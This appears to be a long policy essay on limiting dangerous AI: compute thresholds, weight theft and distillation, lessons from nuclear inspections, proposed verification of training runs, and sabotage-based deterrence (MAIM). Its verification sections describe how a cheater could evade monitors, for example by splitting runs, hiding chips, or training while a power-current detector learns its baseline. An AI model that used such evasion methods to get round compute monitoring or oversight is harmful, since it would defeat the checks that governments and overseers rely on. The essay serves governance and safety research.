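At perhaps $25,000 each, the chips for such a run would cost more than $700 million, not counting the building or electricity. No terrorist group could afford or hide that much hardware, but a government could. An order of that size is no longer large. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. By the middle estimate, smuggled chips would be enough for about 23 such runs at once if all the buyers pooled them.

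By the same arithmetic, the November rule's threshold is strict for now. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the official measure, so the threshold of 12 million equals roughly 760 chips. A company that stayed just below it would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

It will not stay strict, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho puts the fall at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Applied to the example, that gives:

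| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 29,000 | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| Tenfold | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| Fiftyfold | 29,000 | 580 | 12 |

At the middle rate, by the end of 2028 a company could train today's model in about five weeks while staying below the November threshold. BIS could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would affect a larger number of ordinary customers.

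The rows of the table are so far apart because the evidence is poor. Ho admits that the estimate might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast". Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and some tune their models to the tests that researchers use to compare them. A higher estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about loss of control.)

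A small developer would probably gain less than the table implies, for two reasons. First, some improvements help mainly at large scale. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6 times more efficient in small runs and 26 times more efficient in runs thirty times larger. Second, much of the progress seems to come from better training data, some of which is now generated by stronger models, so a latecomer's low training costs depend partly on expensive runs that others have already paid for.

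### What it costs to run a model

Somebody who only wants to use a model can ignore all of this, since the training is already done. Running costs are also falling fast. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

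*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower price decline of five- to tenfold a year, which would cut the cost of the same job to $10 to $40 after two years. The difference hardly matters to an attacker. But a benchmark score differs from a successful attack, and some dangerous tasks may get cheaper more slowly than exam questions.

The hardware is ordinary too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Export controls meant to stop shipments of thousands of data-centre chips will not detect the sale of one gaming computer.

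States are in a different position because they want to run models on a large scale. A government that wanted a million agents searching foreign networks for weaknesses would need many chips, no matter how cheap each agent became to run. Falling prices also help that government, but they help its rivals by the same factor.

### Wartime secrecy

Physicists tried to control nuclear knowledge before anyone had produced bomb material. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the discovery of fission, he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, reporting in April 1939 that each fission released enough new neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

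American journals began to hold back papers on fission in 1940. One unpublished result showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite, rejected it, and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Withholding papers also helped reveal the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

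In a study of Szilard that Hatz summarises, Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. It probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists think harder about what their work could lead to.

The Manhattan Project's much stricter secrecy did not stop spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the device it tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy. An American intelligence report circulated that year gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

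Even so, the stolen design saved the Soviet Union only the cheaper part of the work. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, work that had cost the Americans about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. Nuclear secrets could leak without putting the bomb within everyone's reach because the material was also controlled.

Once a secret is stolen, far fewer obstacles remain with AI than with nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs passed information about the bomb from Los Alamos to Moscow, but the Soviet Union still had to build one. A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished product that can be duplicated at will, without paying for the chips, data and failed experiments that went into developing it.

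### Theft, downloads and imitation

Stealing a large model means copying a large file. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to a thousandth of that rate, copying it takes about three months, which gives the security team a chance to notice. But a busy service has to send its customers far more data than this limit allows, and limiting network traffic does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a hard drive.

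In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had leaked them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

American export law currently barely covers model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule abolished it, as Morrison Foerster notes. The same rule tightened controls on chips. A licence requirement for weights would have given the government a say when a company wanted to place them on servers abroad, though it would not have stopped a spy from stealing them.

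Most people who want a capable model can download one and don't need to steal it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public. The lag can be longer for particular skills, and in July the AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking. It is longer still if one counts the models that leading companies have not released. Even so, it leaves little time for a programme like Project Glasswing.

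A developer can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. In a method called distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can take very little compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early and very small language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

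That result may overstate how well the method works. DistilBERT's developers had the teacher model itself and could train on the probabilities it gave to each possible word, whereas a rival who pays for access usually sees only the finished text. Long tasks that depend on many decisions are probably harder to imitate than short answers. Companies can also forbid such imitation in their terms and close accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. But they can't rule it out, because the answers a rival would train on are the product they sell. A power company, by contrast, can sell electricity from a reactor without teaching its customers anything about plutonium.

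Developers can respond to the leaks by locking up their model weights without keeping everything else secret. They can still publish what they learn about dangerous behaviour, which outsiders need much more than the weights. Hatz cites a warning by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

### What chip control can do about states and small groups

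Chip control has clearly had some effect against a state. China has the money and engineers for as many large data centres as it wants, but it has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Oddly, little of this gap shows in the models. The country with a tenth of the compute has a model three months behind the public frontier. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and published research must each explain part of this, and benchmarks may also make the followers look better than they are. Still, chip control seems to limit how much AI a state can run, and how many large experiments it can try, more than it limits the quality of its best model. That would make it much more useful against a government with millions of hacking agents than against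 a weapons laboratory helped by one very good model.

The November rule might widen the gap because it targets rented compute, but it is only a few weeks old. It could also push China to spend more on making its own chips. That effort is not close to succeeding, according to Epoch AI's figures, and a control that delays progress by several years is useful even if it eventually fails.

Chip control does almost nothing to stop a small group from running an existing model. The group needs a downloaded copy of the model and a rented server, or a good gaming computer if it can make do with a weaker model. It does not need 29,000 chips, or even the 760 at which the November rule begins, and that rule applies only to customers from certain countries. Chip control would help only by preventing someone else from training the model, and it has not prevented Chinese companies from training and publishing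 very good ones.

The old nuclear controls still work against such a group, since no model can supply it with 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Hacking needs no scarce material, so the important decision is the developer's, whether to publish the model's weights. The United States could buy the uranium from Kazakhstan and move it to Tennessee, but publishing weights is irreversible, because no government can buy back a file that thousands of people have already copied.

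## Checking compliance: inspections and monitoring

A government can restrict chip exports on its own, but it can't easily see what a rival does with the chips the rival already has. If two governments agreed to limit AI, each would want a way to check that the other was complying, which specialists call verification. Writers on AI often cite the nuclear record as evidence that rivals can do this. Panda and James McKeon, who both have backgrounds in nuclear policy, complain that these writers tend to treat two different kinds of checking as one.

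IAEA safeguards are meant to detect material missing from the civilian nuclear programme of a country that has promised not to build a bomb. Arms control verification takes place between states that openly have weapons and have agreed to limit them, and each treaty has its own procedure. Verification can be very intrusive, as it was under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It can also be done entirely from a distance, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests. People who write about AI usually apply the IAEA model to the compute that companies use within one country. An American-Chinese limit on military AI would be more like the INF Treaty.

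### Safeguards at civilian sites

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the IAEA's procedure for a country that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons:

1. Declaration: the country lists every site that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and hands over the floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the building, partly to look for hidden rooms.
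2. Accounting: operators record how much material enters, leaves and stays in each area of a site, and the country passes these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Seals and cameras: inspectors put stored material in containers that show whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras running. If nobody has touched a container, the last count still holds and they needn't repeat it.
4. Inspection: inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and make extra visits at random times. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
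5. Follow-up: if the figures don't match, the IAEA asks for an explanation, counts again or requests wider access. It can report the country to the UN Security Council without proving that a bomb programme exists, because it only has to show that it can't confirm compliance.

A country could cheat by emptying a few containers of nuclear material or by taking a little from many. Inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to find emptied ones, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small removals. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

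Baker found no case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these safeguards. Countries that wanted a bomb avoided the safeguards instead. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that routine inspections missed, and part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The system's designers did not intend it to find secret sites, partly because they expected intelligence agencies to do that.

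After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA negotiated an Additional Protocol. It lets inspectors visit almost any location and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In Iran, they found unexplained uranium particles this way at three undeclared sites. But the IAEA still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. It can also be slow. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

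### Satellites, site visits and seismic stations

The first American-Soviet limits, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote sensors because Moscow refused inspections for fear of spying. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show how many warheads each missile carries. START therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, however many it actually carried. New START replaced this rule with a direct count. The host country opened the front end of a missile, keeping the warheads under a soft cover so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

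The INF Treaty went furthest with inspections. According to the LessWrong essay *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory spent two decades X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. About 30 inspectors lived near each site and watched its fence and gates, but they weren't allowed inside.

The SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which was legal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

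The treaties with inspections allowed between 10 and 28 visits a year, and only to declared sites. Each side used satellites, and presumably spies, to look for anything hidden. Neither side accused the other of secretly keeping far more long-range weapons than these treaties allowed. Baker points out that the system is therefore untested against the most serious kind of cheating, although the apparent lack of attempts suggests that both governments expected to get caught. The one grave accusation came from the United States, over a missile that Russia developed in violation of the INF Treaty. It came about five years after development began.

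Test bans rely mainly on sensors. A network of about 300 stations detects vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Analysts work out where a tremor began by comparing when it reached different stations, as they do with earthquakes. Governments built the network for a 1996 treaty that has never entered into force, but it still detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

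### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and the wording of the treaty, as Daley recounts, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors on the ground.

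Neither number, three inspections a year or seven, was a scientific finding. If 100 tremors a year were ambiguous, one of them was a bomb, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of finding the bomb and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites, so much of a visit's value depended on intelligence from other sources. Seven inspections were better than three, but the difference hardly seems large enough to decide whether a ban was safe.

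Opponents of a complete ban also had a real technical objection, because a bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity produces a much weaker tremor. Whether anyone could do this in secret depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents made the assumptions that most favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the trick was and what would happen to a government caught trying it. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes to argue that governments decide politically how much doubt is acceptable, within limits that the science sets. Daley expects the same argument over AI, about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon.

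### What inspections reveal besides compliance

Moscow's worry about spying was reasonable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the same worry to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their finding, a state needs enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other. That level is hardest to find when outsiders can't see enough from a distance and when permitted and prohibited work go on in the same building.

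Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. These differences are one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, though its members also disagreed over export controls and defensive research.

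Outsiders can find AI data centres because they are big buildings that use a great deal of electricity. It is harder to tell what they are used for, because the same chips may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. To find out how large a training run was, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what programs they run. The answers would also reveal to a rival which sites do secret work, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models.

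Daley argues that with AI an improvement in detection can make this exposure worse. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Software that can spot a forbidden training run in patchy data can also work out other things from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips break down.
- The rival can keep the data and analyse it again in five years with better AI, so the inspected country has to assume the worst about what it is giving away.
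- It therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
- Critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, and the inspected country becomes more worried about spying.

The nuclear record suggests that this cycle isn't inevitable. The neutron detector and the cover over the warheads both let inspectors get an answer while hiding most of what they weren't supposed to learn. The IAEA has held sensitive industrial information since 1970, and a history it published in 1998 reported no substantiated case of a leak.

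Cryptography might let AI developers prove that they are complying with a treaty without revealing their secrets. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. A laboratory could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about it. Daley accepts that each proof can limit what it discloses, but argues that a rival could combine many small disclosures with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. That is true, but a rival can collect the images and advertisements without any treaty, so the risk from a treaty depends on how much its data would add.

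Daley wants researchers to measure how much secret information the proposed data would reveal before anyone signs an agreement. They would try to extract secrets by asking repeated questions and by combining the data with other sources. The inspected country would be able to audit what the inspectors kept. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether any system would pass such a test against a determined government.

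### A worked case: declaring large training runs

Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and allow the run to be monitored. The agreement would not limit the size of runs, because its purpose is to avoid surprises. Even this modest agreement makes sense only if neither government expects a small lead to become permanent.

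National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive reports based on these records, compare them with lists of chips, and request a visit if it found a discrepancy. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

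Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how chips could record evidence of a training run. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of those weights and compute its hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. The developer would also keep a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could then check, without seeing the data or weights directly, that training according to the transcript would produce weights with that fingerprint. Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could invent a false transcript to match, but treats this as a problem for further research.

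A visit to a data centre would be fairly simple. The inspector would ask for particular chips by serial number, confirm that they are the right ones, read their logs and look for signs of tampering. A company that didn't want inspectors in the building could send the servers to a neutral site.

Suppose a laboratory in either country reports that 29,000 chips, enough to train a frontier-scale model in about 100 days, are answering customers' questions. In fact it is using them to train an undeclared model. Several things could give it away:

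- The weights of a model in service stay the same, but fingerprints from these chips would keep changing.
- If the laboratory had disabled the logging, inspectors might find chips with missing records or physical damage.
- Chips that are training a model together exchange far more data than chips that are answering questions, so the network traffic would look wrong.
- Someone who worked on the project might report it.

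The laboratory would do better to avoid the monitored site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a cheat could split a large run among small, innocent-looking data centres. As methods for splitting runs improve, inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. The laboratory could also find a more efficient training method and stay below the threshold without breaking any rule. Or it could improve a finished model by giving it more time to reason about each answer, which may need no new training run.

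Inspectors also have to arrive in time. Monthly visits give them about three chances to catch a 100-day training run, but a laboratory with ten times as many chips could finish the same run in about ten days, possibly between two visits. Daley writes that a system that finds the run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would therefore need some form of continuous monitoring as well as occasional visits.

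### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share f of the listed chips is in violation, a chip chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all clean with probability of about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore about:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are in violation and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Smaller violations take more work to find:

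| Share of listed chips in violation | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The total number of chips affects how many checks inspectors have to do, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. A run on 29,000 chips would use 10 per cent of a country's stock of 290,000 but only 1 per cent of a stock of 2.9 million, so inspectors have to do about ten times as many checks for the larger stock.

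Shavit estimated how many checks inspectors would need to make in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021.

The formula assumes that chips are chosen at random, that the operator does not learn of the choice early enough to swap or clean them, and that each check detects any violation. If a chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average, about 5 per cent of the chips used throughout a month will have saved none, which lowers the chance of detection in the example from 95 to 94 per cent. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If one clean chip in 1,000 looked suspicious, about a quarter of rounds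 of 300 checks would produce at least one unfounded suspicion, and the inspected government might well accuse the inspectors of bad faith.

Above all, the formula works only if every chip is on the list. If a laboratory trains its secret model on undeclared chips, none of the listed chips will be in violation, and inspectors would find nothing even if they checked them all. Iraq evaded the IAEA in the same way, by using facilities it had not declared.

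Baker describes how governments could keep such a list complete. They could put meters on chip-making machines, watch factory gates, track purchases of special equipment and check at random that listed chips were where they should be. Satellites and short-notice visits could help find hidden data centres. A complete list is fairly realistic for new chips, because so few factories make them, but harder for older ones. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to locate them all. China would also have to list its smuggled chips, and so tell the United States about chips that Chinese companies obtained in breach of American law.

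### What researchers have built since 2023

In 2023, Baker drew optimistic conclusions from the nuclear record. The strongest system in each of the three fields (nonproliferation, limits on arsenals and test bans) had no known major failure, and each had grown out of a weaker one. Rough calculations suggested that inspecting AI chips would cost less than inspecting nuclear material, or at any rate less than ten times as much. Baker thought AI treaties would present challenges that governments had managed before, provided that researchers first developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments first set up a limited system they could expand quickly.

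Those conditions are demanding. The clean record is also less impressive than it sounds, because few governments tested the strongest systems and violations could have stayed secret from the public, as Baker acknowledges.

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six sources of evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could in principle reveal a violation without the others. But many of the technical tools did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and the team thought a government could probably get round them unless much more research was done on them. The methods that depend on people were nearly ready, but they work only if someone who knows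 about the cheating is willing to talk or can't lie convincingly.

Some of the missing tools now exist as experiments. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to measure the current flowing into a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering questions, then flagged anything different. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training as permitted work. When training alternated with ordinary use, the program caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

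One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a low rate for a single chip, but at that rate 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raise them together, as should happen during a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors are recording what normal work looks like. The program can then learn to treat training as normal, and may miss the real violation without any sign that something is wrong.

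A second approach is closer to financial auditing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to research on more capable models, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database in which a company would log each job, with the chips, model and data it used. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, about twice as many as the secret run in the worked case needed. The reports would therefore be better at showing whether a company had changed its priorities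 than at ruling out one hidden project.

Researchers also disagree about what to check first. It is probably easier to confirm that chips are running only approved models than that training stays within a limit. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against concentrating on the easier check. The easier check would suit a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allowed some training would also need the harder one.

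The field has grown quickly. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, found that the available methods varied in maturity and needed more testing.

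Little of this is ready for use. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who posts as David (in Somerville) and disclaims any expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since checking that a building uses almost no electricity is much easier than checking what 100,000 busy chips are doing.

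In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts on both sides can confirm. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm, and research into what happens inside a model has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. They therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control instead of leaving it to diplomats.

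Their objection is strongest against rules about how a model behaves, such as a ban on military models that tend to escalate a crisis. It is weaker against rules about compute, because both sides can measure electric current, heat and network traffic. But a limit on compute is useful only if the amount of compute roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, and rapid improvements in training methods make it a less reliable indicator each year.

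NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, rejects the whole approach for much the same reason as Horowitz and Kahn. It adds that the rivalry over AI is an industrial competition for chips, factories, skilled people and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit. This is a good reason to doubt that governments could agree on a cap, but a weaker objection to the agreement in Daley's example, which would only require them to declare what they were doing.

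### Misuse of a finished model

None of these methods detects misuse of a model that has already been trained. Shavit's proposal does not cover the copying and use of finished models, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A criminal who retrains a downloaded model needs a tiny fraction of that computing power. To catch such a person through hardware, a government would have to monitor what everyone does on their own computers, which Shavit considers ethically unacceptable.

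Governments that misuse AI would also go undetected. An inspector could confirm that a military data centre ran only approved models, but an approved model can break into a hospital's network or suggest a school as a target. The inspector would have to read the requests sent to the model to tell an attack from defensive work, and no army is likely to show those requests to a rival.

Developers can monitor the models they host, as Anthropic did when it caught GTG-1002, but not copies that run on a government's own machines. Inspections of training could still give governments some warning of a dangerous model before its developer decides whether to release the weights.

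## Deterrence by threat of retaliation or sabotage

Inspectors can report that a government is breaking an agreement, but they can't make it stop. During the Cold War the superpowers relied mainly on deterrence, which means discouraging an action by making it look too dangerous or too unlikely to succeed. Some writers now propose using threats in a similar way to stop any country from dominating the world with AI.

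### How nuclear deterrence works

If one country could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, it would have little to fear from attacking. Its rival would know this, and might fire first in a crisis to avoid losing its weapons. Nuclear powers therefore build second-strike forces, which could survive an attack and still hit the attacker. Submarines are especially good for this because they are hard to find. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted enough surviving weapons to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

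The victim also has to know who attacked, and the attacker has to believe that the victim would retaliate. When two countries both meet these conditions, neither can destroy the other and survive. This is mutual assured destruction (MAD), and it depends on both countries staying vulnerable. The 1972 agreements restricted missile defences for that reason. A country that struck first and could then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left would no longer have to fear retaliation.

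### How well it has worked

No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, and deterrence is probably a major reason. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions rather than go to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But memories of the Second World War and a growing feeling that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable may also have helped. Deterrence has also failed to prevent smaller wars. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

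Deterrence came close to failing during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 data from a training exercise caused American warning computers to show a massive Soviet attack.

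The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for 77 years (0.99^77). At the same rate, the chance of a war within 300 years would be 95 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call the failure of deterrence in the long run a "statistical near-certainty". That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however small, but not if governments keep reducing it fast enough.

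### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart to MAD, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the superintelligence, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project rather than wait, and if every government expects this, a bid for dominance looks futile.

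Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They accept that it differs from MAD in important ways:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems about to give a rival dominance |
| The response | Retaliation against the attacker's country | Sabotage of the project |
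| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres and AI companies |
| Whether the victim must know who attacked | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until governments can verify limits on AI |

Sabotage could begin with secret interference in a training run. If that failed, a government could launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Supporters of MAIM propose several measures to limit this escalation. Rivals would discuss which projects they would not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses, so that a mild warning came before a severe attack. They would build data centres away from cities and eventually open them to inspection. They would also leave their AI projects vulnerable enough that a rival could still hope to disable them.

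That last measure resembles the 1972 limits on missile defences, but unlike those limits, it could help criminals and terrorists steal model weights. A laboratory that is easier for a foreign intelligence service to enter is probably easier for thieves to enter too.

### Seeing the project and judging when to act

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. AI companies may be near that point, judging by the technologists' warning of July 2026, though they are approaching it gradually. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but if AI does 60 per cent of a company's research this year, 80 per cent next year and 95 per cent the year after, it is hard to say when a rival should attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual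 sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that a model trained to be good at programming also becomes better at AI research, so a government can't object to one without objecting to the other. He also argues that a recursion, once started, might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years are more likely, which would leave time to act.

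Rivals may also misread what they see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts can underestimate a rival's progress too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had developed much more cheaply than American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. More spying would help, but the target can't easily tell whether a spy wants to measure its progress or steal its methods.

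Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the vague threat worked, because we don't know whether anyone able to take down the grid wanted to. The cases also differ, because a government knows whether it has ordered an attack on a power grid, but one that lets its companies automate their research may not realise that it has done anything provocative.

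The higher the stakes, the less certain a government needs to be before it sabotages a rival's project. Suppose C is the expected harm from sabotage, including the risk of war, and D is the harm from falling under the rival's domination. If sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the project would lead to domination is greater than C ÷ D. A leader who thinks domination would be 20 times as bad as sabotage would therefore act on a chance of just over 5 per cent. If leaders regularly acted on chances that small, about 19 out of 20 attacks would hit projects that would not have led to domination.

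### What sabotage could achieve

Damaging an AI project is much easier than stopping it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, and engineers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but never halting them.

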